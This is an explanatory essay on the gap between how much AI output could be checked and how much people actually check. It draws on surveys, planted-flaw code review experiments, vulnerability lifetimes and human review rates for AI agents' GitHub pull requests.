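# How much checkable AI output do people check?

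## What it means for an AI output to be verifiable, checked or verified

People can check much of what AI systems produce. They can read code before they use it, work through a proof, look up a citation, or record a forecast and later compare it with what happened. How often they do so, and how often they catch the mistakes, are separate questions.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent, a system that edits code and runs commands on its own, to fix how an online shop calculates delivery charges. The agent writes the fix and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the project. The automated tests pass. A colleague sees the test results and forty lines of tidy code, and approves the change without reading it, though reading it would have taken perhaps ten minutes. *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, a guide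 from the code-hosting company GitHub, says its readers have probably done something similar, merging a change that passed its tests and looked clean without realising that an agent had written it.

### Three terms and an argument

An output is *verifiable* if an available person or program could carry out a check on it without spending too much time, effort or money. It is *checked* if a person or program carried out such a check, even if that check would have missed an error. It is *verified* if it passed a check good enough to justify relying on it.

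The delivery fix was verifiable, but no person checked it. Tests checked it, but only for the faults they cover. They may confirm that a parcel to Leeds costs the right amount without checking whether the new code writes customers' addresses to a public log. So "checked" always means checked by a particular method for a particular kind of fault.

The *verification gap* is the difference between the share of outputs that are verifiable and the share that are verified. It matters for an argument about AI safety. Nobody has proved that today's AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably pursue what their developers and users want. According to the *verifiability reply*, people can use these systems safely anyway because they can check what the systems produce. A wrong proof or a sabotaged program does no damage if somebody catches it before anyone relies on it.

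The premise of that argument is that people could verify the output, but its conclusion depends on whether they do. If 90% of a system's output is verifiable and people verify 20% of it, they are still trusting the system for the other 80%.

### What makes a task easy to verify

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that put a task within easy reach of a check:

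- There is an objective truth, so everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely (Wei calls this low noise).
- It is possible to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse, and not just pass or fail them.

Tasks differ in how long an answer takes to check compared with how long it takes to produce. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparing an answer key, or a thorough set of test cases for a program, can make a tedious check quick.

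Wei's purpose is to explain what AI systems learn to do well. Under the "verifier's law" of the title, AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easily its solutions can be verified, because developers who can score attempts can train a system on the scores. A program scores the attempts during that kind of training, but once the system is in use, even a four-second check happens only if somebody arranges it. All five properties describe tasks, so even if Wei is right about every one of them (and leaving aside the dispute over whether verifying is generally easier than generating), we can't infer from them how much people check.

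The same code can be easy to verify in one respect and hard in another. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but an expert would need much longer to determine whether the site leaks passwords.

Economists have a quantity with a confusingly similar name. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents take over more and more tasks. Their "verifiable share" is the share of tasks that meet two conditions at once: an agent can do the task for less than the human wage, and a human can verify the result for less than the verification budget, the most that anyone is willing to pay for that assurance. With tasks *i* spread along a line from 0 to 1, they write it as

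s_v = ∫₀¹ 1[c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B] di

Here c_A is the cost to automate a task, w the wage, c_H the cost to verify the result and B the budget. The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When calculating risk, Catalini and colleagues treat the same quantity as a share of the work that firms give to agents rather than of all tasks. For example, if agents were cheaper than people at 60% of tasks, and people could afford to verify two thirds of those, the verifiable share would be 40% of all tasks but 67% of the tasks that agents do.

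That second figure comes close to the share of AI outputs that are verifiable in the sense defined above, but it doesn't measure checking. Catalini and colleagues multiply the verifiable share by total agent labour, label the product "verified agents", and count only the remainder as work that nobody has reliably verified. This in effect assumes that every affordable check gets done and works. They warn that if firms use AI to verify AI, the measured share will rise while real alignment gets worse. The assumption may be a fair simplification for a theory of what verification costs, but it makes their share an upper limit on how much work is verified, not an estimate of it.

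### The arithmetic of partial checking

Four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of what checking achieves. Let *v* be the share of outputs that are verifiable. Let *c* be the checking rate, the share of verifiable outputs that somebody or something checks (it has nothing to do with the costs in the formula above). Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that a check finds an error that is present, and let *e* be the share of outputs that contain an error. Suppose that errors fall evenly, so that the outputs people check are neither better nor worse than the rest, and that people throw out every flawed output they find. Then the share of errors that checking removes is

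v × c × d

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed (e = 0.1). Nine tenths of the outputs are verifiable (v = 0.9), people check half of those (c = 0.5), and checking finds half of the flaws in the outputs checked (d = 0.5).

| Invented example | Outputs | Flawed | Caught | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not verifiable | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Verifiable, but nobody checks | 450 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
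| Checked | 450 | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 22.5 | 77.5 |

After people discard the 22.5 flawed outputs they catch (an average over many such batches), they accept 977.5, of which 77.5, or about 7.9%, are flawed. Without checking, 10% would be flawed. In general, the flawed share of accepted outputs is e(1 − vcd)/(1 − evcd).

In this example, checking removes about 22% of the errors from an AI system whose output is 90% verifiable. Making all of the output verifiable would lower the flawed share only from 7.9% to 7.7%. If people instead checked every verifiable output, the flawed share would fall to 5.8%. It would fall to the same level if they checked only half of the verifiable outputs but caught every error in them. Checking every verifiable output and catching every error would lower it to 1.1%. Verifiability is already near its limit here, so nearly all the room for improvement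 is in how much of the verifiable output people check and how many of its errors they catch.

What about the individual output that somebody did check, and that passed? Of everything people check, a share e is flawed, and a fraction 1 − d of those flaws slips through. Flawed outputs that pass therefore make up e(1 − d) of the checked pile. The check stops ed of the pile and lets 1 − ed through. Dividing one by the other gives the probability that an output is still flawed after passing:

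e(1 − d)/(1 − ed)

With the invented numbers, that is 0.05/0.95, about 5.3% or one in nineteen, so the check has roughly halved the risk. That may be acceptable for a restaurant suggestion, but not for code that calculates a drug dose, which would then be checked but not verified. To lower the risk to 1% at the same error rate, the check would have to find about 91% of the flaws. The verification gap also depends on how much risk is acceptable. In the example, 90% of the outputs are verifiable. If a 5.3% risk is acceptable, every output that passed is verified, about 43% of the total, and the gap is about 47 percentage points. If it is not, none are verified and the gap is the full 90 points.

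The weakest part of the formula v × c × d is probably its assumption that errors fall evenly. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked Americans an open question in May 2025 about whether and why they check. In 11% of the 890 usable answers, people described checking when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or clashed with what they already knew. People who do this will check flawed outputs more often than sound ones, so the formula understates how many errors they catch. But the errors they miss will be the plausible ones, a problem that Kelley and colleagues also raise. If mistakes instead cluster in the outputs that are hardest to verify, the formula overstates how many of them checking removes. It also leaves out false alarms, where a checker rejects a sound output.

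### How researchers measure checking and detection

Surveys and records of behaviour bear on c, and experiments with planted errors bear on d. Both need some care.

Surveys count people, while c is a share of outputs. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never verified responses and 14 said they always did, which leaves 94.7% who verify some of the time. Even if all 1,000 people were truthful and used chatbots equally often, c could be almost anywhere between 1% and 96%. The form of the question also seems to matter. In a survey from the same month and country, 13% of the people who answered Kelley and colleagues in their own words wrote that they always check, about nine times the share that Warren and colleagues found.

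For its 2026 report, Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers and asked a more precise question, which gives a somewhat more useful number. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in the answer. About 96% of the developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, and 48% said they always verify it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). If those answers are accurate, and the developers who always verify produce as much AI code as the others, then c is at least 48%. But "verify" could mean anything from reading every line to glancing at the code.

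Records of what people did do not depend on their memory or candour. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, logged the mouse movements of 12 students who were assigned to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. The sample was very small, and some students may have known the answers already. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub. Such records can miss checking that happened, because a developer may read the code closely and merge it without comment. They can also include checking that didn't happen, because a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review even if the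 person who wrote it read nothing.

Detection is harder to observe because the researcher has to know about the errors that everyone missed. Counting the errors that checkers find in ordinary work gives only e × d, the error rate times the share of errors caught. A team that finds flaws in 5% of what it checks may have a 5% error rate and perfect checkers, or a 10% error rate and checkers who miss half. Researchers can separate the two by planting a known number of errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, so its d was 0.71 on those errors, and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that escaped every system were deletions, which left something missing from the paper but nothing wrong on the page. The study tested AI systems rather than people and did not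 count false alarms. It is also unknown whether planted errors resemble the ones that real authors make.

Human checkers have done worse on AI answers about everyday decisions, such as planning a trip within a hotel budget. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such answers in *Is That Clear?*. In a pilot with 21 participants, six identified an answer that broke a stated requirement, and only one identified an answer that contradicted its own source. In the main experiment, with 180 participants, the assistant asked half of them clarifying questions before it answered. That half spent less time reviewing the answers than the other half and more often accepted a flawed answer unchanged. The instructions never mentioned errors, so participants could miss one either by overlooking it while reading carefully or by not looking at all. The experiment therefore measures something nearer to c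 × d than to d alone. Of these 180 participants, 143 said that in daily life they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they work with AI.

The detection rate also depends on the checker's tools. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to vet AI-generated answers using the full source document, a few retrieved passages, or an explanation written by a language model. People worked faster with the passages or explanations than with the full document. But those with explanations relied more on the answers and became worse at spotting wrong ones, while their confidence stayed high.

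## Code reviewers and the vulnerabilities they miss

Researchers have planted flaws in code to see how many of them programmers find when they review it. People wrote all the code in the experiments below, so the results are a baseline for the review of AI-written code, not a measurement of it.

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out the code inspection, a highly structured procedure in which reviewers met to go through the code together. Most organisations now use a lighter process, which Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) describe in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* A developer uploads the new and altered files to a review tool, with a short description. The tool notifies the reviewers and can show them the old and new versions side by side. They read the change when it suits them and comment on particular lines or on the whole change. The developer then uploads a revised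 version, and the cycle repeats until the reviewers approve the change or the developer abandons it.

This is much quicker than a meeting. But as Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues note in *Less is More* (2022), it lacks the structure and controls that kept inspections reliable, and its results are less predictable.

### How many reviewers find a planted flaw

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java from a program that manages employees' holidays. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The reviewers knew that the study was about code review but not that it was about security. Each was randomly given one of two versions of the code.

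In one version, which 80 people reviewed, the flaw was an SQL injection, one of the best-known software vulnerabilities. The program looked up an employee by pasting an employee number from outside the program directly into a database command. Someone who supplies SQL code instead of a number can make the command match every employee in the table.

The other 66 people reviewed code that accepted a quantity without checking whether it was negative. For example, if a program subtracts the days of leave an employee requests from the days they have left, a request for minus five days adds five days to their allowance. In both versions, the code shown was enough to spot the flaw and work out how somebody could abuse it.

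The SQL injection was much easier to find: 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) reported it, while only 14 of 66 (21%) reported the unchecked quantity. (The paper's text gives 18% for the quantity, which does not match the counts in its own table. All percentages here come from the counts.)

The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity, 7 found it. Sixty people, 41% of all participants, never found the vulnerability in the code they reviewed.

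The results from before the warning are estimates of the detection rate, *d*. Suppose that one change in ten contains a flaw of this kind, and that reviewers stop every flaw they notice. Review would then lower the flawed share of approved changes from 10% to 3.7% if the detection rate were 65%, but only to 8.0% if it were 21%. At the lower rate, approval would be very weak evidence that a change has no such flaw.

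In the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when asked to look for security problems. This time all 150 participants got the same code, 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service and contained two flaws. When a database operation failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, where anyone with access could read them. The program also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated hash algorithm. A hash algorithm turns a password into a code so that the program does not have to store the password itself, but MD5 runs so fast that an attacker can try enormous numbers of guesses.

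One group got no special instructions. The researchers asked the other three to focus on security, and two of those also got a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the broken hash algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
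| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference. Reviewers who got it and no checklist found 54% of the flaws, about 4.4 times the 12% found by reviewers without instructions. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Odds here are flaws found divided by flaws missed. Each reviewer had two chances to find a flaw. The 41 people with the instruction and no checklist found 44 flaws and missed 38, which gives odds of about 1.16. The 33 people without instructions found 8 and missed 58, which gives odds of about 0.14. The first odds are about 8.4 times the second. The 2021 paper also uses an odds ratio when it states that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the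 SQL injection than the unchecked quantity. The detection rates were 65% for the SQL injection and 21% for the unchecked quantity, a ratio of about three.

The checklists brought no measurable improvement, even though they pointed to the kinds of flaw that were in the code. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points. But a checklist might not help, because it can remind a reviewer to ask whether the hash algorithm is safe, but the reviewer still has to know the answer. One participant with a checklist judged MD5, which is unsafe, to be a good choice.

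### Not looking and not seeing

A reviewer may miss a flaw because they weren't looking for that kind of problem, or because they looked for it and failed to recognise it. The two experiments make it possible to separate these cases, at least roughly.

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found only with a prompt | Missed even with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Unchecked negative quantity | 21% | 11% | 68% |
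| Password leak | 3% | 43% | 54% |
| Broken hash algorithm | 21% | 40% | 39% |

For the SQL injection and the quantity, the prompt was the warning, and the same people reviewed the code twice. For the password leak and the hash algorithm, the prompt was the instruction to look for security problems, and the middle column shows the difference between reviewers who got that instruction and those who didn't.

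Nearly half of the reviewers found the password leak when they were thinking about security, but only one found it unprompted. That reviewer worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Most reviewers missed the unchecked quantity even when they knew something was wrong. Braz and colleagues think the SQL injection was easier to find because it follows a pattern developers know from textbooks, whereas reviewers had to imagine the attack on the quantity for themselves.

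The last column reflects more than inability, though. When the researchers asked people why they had missed the unchecked quantity, they blamed a lack of attention in ten answers and a lack of knowledge or experience in six. In another eight, they said they had mistaken a different bug for the vulnerability, which would have given them little reason to keep reading. The researchers had planted that bug, an ordinary programming error, to see whether participants were making an effort.

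Developers' accounts of their work also suggest that many don't look for vulnerabilities. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners, 105 of whom worked on software where security matters. When asked which issues they focus on in a review, 9 mentioned security, but when asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. In the 2022 experiment, three participants in the group without instructions said that finding the weak hash algorithm was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone else would assess security separately.

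A team could easily instruct reviewers to look for security problems in every review, whereas it could warn them that a particular change contains a vulnerability only if somebody already knew about it. But the participants followed the instruction once, in an experiment, and it may not work as well when reviewers see it repeatedly.

Detection rates in ordinary work could be higher or lower than in these experiments. Braz and colleagues point out that developers may pay more attention when they review changes to their own projects, because more is at stake. The participants reviewed code that belonged to nobody they knew, had no colleague to ask, and faced no consequences for missing a flaw. But real changes are often larger and more tangled than 160 lines of self-contained Java, and the researchers excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review, which reviewers at work can do. The participants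 were also volunteers, and only about three in ten of those who opened the first page (472 people in the 2021 experiment and 522 in the 2022 one) ended up in the results. The differences between flaws are probably more trustworthy than any single figure. Without a prompt, detection rates ranged from 3% to 65%, depending on the flaw, so no one number can describe how well code review works.

### Which real defects get past reviewers

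Chromium OS is the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's Chromebook laptops, and reviewers must approve every change to it. Paul and colleagues went through 404,878 of its review requests from 2011 to 2019. They identified 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security defect and 374 in which the reviewers approved a change that contained one. They then compared the two groups in a case-control study.

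Reviewers caught 58% of the security defects in the two groups combined, but this is not a detection rate, because the researchers collected the groups in different ways. They found the catches by searching the review comments for 105 keywords and reading through the matches. They found the misses by taking security bugs that developers had already fixed and tracing them back to the changes that introduced them. The data therefore leave out catches that reviewers described in other words and defects that nobody has found yet.

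The comparison between types of defect is more useful:

| Type of defect | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (parts of a program interfering with each other's timing) | 73 | 10 |
| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
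| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines of code and to miss those that require running the program or understanding a larger part of it. A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function by its name, but to notice a missing input check, they have to think of something that isn't in the code. Both flaws in the 2021 experiment were missing input checks, so the experiment and the project records both indicate that this type is hard to catch.

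The keyword search may explain part of this contrast, however. The list included the names of several dangerous functions and the word "race", but no general word for checking input, such as "validate", so the researchers could more easily overlook comments about missing checks. That probably doesn't explain all of a split as wide as 53 to 0 against 9 to 72.

Reviewers were also less likely to catch a defect when the change touched many folders of code. The odds of catching one were about four and a half times as high when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because people read bug fixes more carefully. Paul and colleagues were surprised that reviewers who had done more reviews did slightly worse. They suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or hurried, or that finding security defects takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach.

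The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Extra reviewers would help if their chances of noticing a problem were independent. If two people each had a 21% chance of noticing an unchecked quantity, at least one of them would then notice it 38% of the time. But reviewers with the same training and habits tend to miss the same things. Risky changes may also attract more reviewers, which would hide any benefit of having more. That possibility remains because the study was based on ordinary work in a single project, where reviewers were not assigned at random.

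### Code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked where people looked while reviewing code, to test whether they review it differently when they believe an AI system wrote it. The 32 participants were practitioners from 20 organisations, and each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. In some files, a label attributed certain passages to an AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The tool did not exist, and people had written all the code, to which the researchers had added some faults. Every passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code.

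The label made people look longer, but mainly at code that took some effort to understand. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) more on a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (a third) more on six lines with nested conditions. The difference was negligible on very short or simple passages.

By the researchers' measure, the AI label did not change how closely participants read the code. Readers' eyes jump from point to point, and short jumps suggest careful, line-by-line reading while long ones suggest skimming. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label, although many participants said in interviews that they had read the AI-labelled code more thoroughly.

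The experiment doesn't settle whether the label helps people find faults, because Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found the planted ones. The length of eye movements is an indirect measure, and a person who looks at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it. Khojah and colleagues mention earlier research in which looking longer at faulty code was associated with finding more bugs.

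A change in what people look for could matter more than a few extra seconds. Twenty of the 32 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, while the other twelve said they judged the labelled code differently. Those who distrusted AI concentrated on whether the logic was correct, while those who trusted it more concentrated on readability and consistency because they expected fewer logical errors. If the experiments with security instructions are any guide, reviewers who look for style problems in AI-written code will often miss errors in its logic. Reviewers at work may also have no label showing whether AI wrote the code.

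### Flaws that stay in open code for years

When reviewers miss a flaw in an open-source program, anyone can still find it later, because the code is public. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the time from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that fixed it, using more than 5,400 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average was 1,501 days, or a little over four years, and half of the flaws lasted longer than 1,078 days, about three years.

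The average varied by project, from about 2.1 years in Chromium, the browser Google Chrome is based on, to 7.1 years in OpenSSL, which many programs use to encrypt their internet traffic. It was 3.7 years in Firefox and 4.7 years in the Linux kernel.

For most of these flaws, the researchers had to estimate the starting date from the history of the lines that the fix changed. An estimate for a single flaw can be off by years, but the errors largely cancel out in averages. On 1,171 flaws with known dates, the method overstated the average lifetime by 117 days.

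The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw that has survived five years is no more likely to be fixed in the coming year than one that is a week old. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, that chance is about 22% a year, and about 9% of flaws would last longer than ten years. The data cover only flaws that somebody found and fixed, not those still in the code, so the true average is probably longer.

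The average age of the flaws that developers fixed also rose, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than that they were clearing a backlog of old flaws and adding few new ones. In the second case, the distribution of ages should have changed shape, but it stayed exponential.

Other studies give somewhat different figures. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) estimates the average lifetime of 549 Android vulnerabilities at 883 to 1,350 days. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives about four years before detection, but notes that its method probably overstates the time. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the flaws in another large sample went unfixed for more than a year.

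In 2026, AI models began finding flaws like these in large numbers. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the browser's own developers describe using several AI models, most notably one from the AI company Anthropic. Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had identified, of which the developers rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Two of the bugs they describe finding with AI were 15 and 20 years old. In April 2026 they released fixes for 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025.

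Firefox's developers and outside researchers had been hunting for security bugs in it for years, partly with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Mozilla had also tried earlier AI models, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer system could write and run a test for each possible bug and discard any it could not reproduce. This made it easy to check a lot of old code, but people still had to deal with the results, and more than 100 contributed code to the effort.

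*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a bug's age is a poor measure of a discovery, because it indicates neither how serious the bug is nor how hard it was to find. Somebody may also have known about an old bug already. That is a fair objection to using a 20-year-old bug as proof of a model's skill. Age still matters for the verification gap, because it shows how long people relied on flawed code. But it doesn't show whether reviewers read the faulty lines and missed the flaw, or whether nobody looked at them closely.

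Mozilla explains that a single high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, because an attacker would have to get through several layers of protection. The 271 bugs don't give a detection rate, since nobody knows how many the model missed. Mozilla's developers say that Firefox still has hidden bugs. So far they have mostly run the system on existing files, but they plan to run it on each new change as it enters the code.

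## Pull requests written by AI agents

In the review experiments, researchers gave code to people who had agreed to read it, but at work someone first has to decide to look. Public GitHub records give a rough idea of how often anyone looks at code written by an AI agent.

### Where a person could look

The delivery fix described earlier passes several points at which a person could check it:

1. The programmer who gave the agent the task can read its edits before the pull request opens.
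2. Once it is open, automated tests run and an AI reviewer may comment. A person can look at the results, but nothing forces anyone to.
3. A colleague can read the change, ask for revisions and approve it.
4. Whoever merges the change can read it one last time.
5. After the merge, somebody may notice a fault, and a person or an agent then opens a second pull request to fix it.

Only some of this checking is recorded. A programmer who studied every line at the first step can leave the same record as one who studied none.

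### Who reviews the changes

Much of the research on agents' code uses AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests labelled by whether an agent or a person wrote them. Duma and colleagues studied those from repositories (projects' stores of code) with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of the agents' pull requests. They also looked at who reviewed the rest, and compared agents' changes with human-written ones in repositories that had both.

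| Recorded reviewers | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| *Any person* | *15.9%* | *30.1%* | *30.8%* |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

Of the agent-written pull requests, 61.4% had no review. Of the 12,975 that did, 58.8% had only AI reviewers. A person helped review the other 5,350, about 16% of all the agent-written pull requests, so 84% had no recorded human reviewer. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) mistakenly cites the 61.4% as the share without human review.

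In repositories that had both kinds of pull request (the last two columns), a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and about 31% of the human-written ones. Agents' changes were slightly more likely to get some kind of review. These projects also left much of people's code without a recorded human review, so part of the verification gap is older than AI agents. The comparison can't show exactly how much of the gap is older, because AI was already reviewing the human-written changes too. People might have reviewed some of those if no AI reviewer had been available.

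The low overall figure comes mostly from the other repositories. They had 23,980 agent-written pull requests (the first column minus the second), and a person reviewed about 10% of those. Some of these repositories may belong to programmers who have no colleague to review the agent's work, but Duma and colleagues did not look into this.

Even where review rates are equal, agents' code may get less human attention in total. A person who writes a change by hand has thought about it before anyone reviews it, whereas the reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to read it.

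These records probably understate how much people check, since a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) may read and approve a change without commenting. Duma and colleagues say their results are not definitive evidence of reduced oversight. The dataset also includes pull requests that nobody merged, and a flawed change does no harm if the project never uses it. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

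A human comment doesn't always mean a person evaluated the code. People wrote 11,118 of the 39,122 review comments on agents' pull requests. Duma and colleagues sorted these with a set of text rules, which agreed with their own reading in 96.5% of 800 test cases. About 28% of the human comments steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a failed formatting check, and 7% were commands to other automated tools. The remaining 65% could be anything from detailed criticism to "thanks".

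In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were steering, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes. Excluding steering and commands to other tools, people left about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. Excluding steering may exaggerate the difference, because a reviewer who asks a human author to fix a calculation counts as reviewing, while one who names an agent and tells it to fix the same calculation counts as steering, even if both read the code equally closely.

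### After the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests from the AIDev dataset to see how often they needed repair. All the pull requests came from repositories with at least 500 stars. The agents' changes dated from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe much weaker agents than those available now.

The researchers first looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, were merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Many were unrelated to the original change, so the researchers used an AI model to judge whether each one repaired a problem that the original had introduced. A researcher rechecked 60 of the fixes the model had accepted and found that it had been right to accept 54.

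Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged changes (74 of 2,012) needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, an agent's change was about 1.6 times as likely to need one as a person's. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be quite small or more than twofold.

That difference is modest, and it covers only faults that somebody noticed and repaired quickly. If security flaws last as long as Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated, developers would fix only about 2% of them within 30 days. The comparison would also be misleading if people watched agents' code more or less closely than human code after merging it.

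It isn't clear from the data whether more review would have prevented the fixes. Across all repositories, agents' changes that later needed a fix had gone through slightly shorter reviews with fewer comments and other review entries. Within a single repository the pattern reversed: a change with ten times as many review entries had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. A likely explanation is that difficult changes attract both more discussion and more faults. The agents themselves did much of the repair work. In 70% of cases the same agent that had written the original change also opened the fix, and people opened 27%. (This is a record of who wrote the repair, not of who noticed the fault.)

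Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, studied 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. They ran a code-scanning program, SonarQube, on each project before and after the merge. By their count, 190 of the fixes (16%) introduced at least one new issue. Of the 1,190 new issues, 1,059 were "code smells", such as needless repetition, which make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Another 83 were pieces of security-sensitive code that someone should inspect, and 48 were bugs. The scanner rated 41 of the bugs in its most serious category. Nearly half of the 48 were calls that gave a function the wrong number of inputs, which can stop a Python program with an error.

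These figures have no human baseline, so they can't show whether agents introduce more issues than people do. Scanners can also raise false alarms. But a scanner could have flagged all of these issues before the merge, so in those projects either nobody ran one or people merged the change despite the warning.

### What developers say they do

Surveys cover private code and reading that leaves no comment, both of which are missing from GitHub's public records. In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers said they always verify AI-generated code. Some of the other 52% may check nine times out of ten and others never. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* used this result for its headline claim that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code, which the survey doesn't support.

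ITPro also gives possible reasons for skipping the check. In the survey, 38% of developers said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, and 61% agreed that it often looks correct but isn't reliable. Developers estimated that AI wrote or helped write 42% of the code they committed. Sonar reports that 58% use AI for business-critical or mission-critical services, so the unchecked code isn't confined to prototypes.

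Sonar says that this leads to "verification debt", a term that Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, had used at a conference the previous December. Like "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder, the name suggests that a team that skips a check will have more work later, when it has to understand the code to repair it. Sonar sells a scanner, SonarQube, to reduce this debt, and says that its users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI code. But companies that buy scanners may also be more careful in other ways, so this isn't good evidence that the scanner prevents outages.

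*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one multinational software company in July and August 2026, and asked how thoroughly they reviewed code. Among those who answered, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. Of the developers who could compare, 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding and 19% said less often. One developer said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review". Many also reported overly large pull requests and pressure to review faster.

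Nearly half (49%) said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. This supports the worry that the reviewer is sometimes the first person to read an agent's code.

Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to review code, and most of the people asked about its effects thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Reviewers also said their attention had moved from details towards design and purpose. That is sensible if AI catches the detailed mistakes. If it doesn't, reviewers could miss them too, since people in the planted-vulnerability experiments often missed flaws they weren't looking for.

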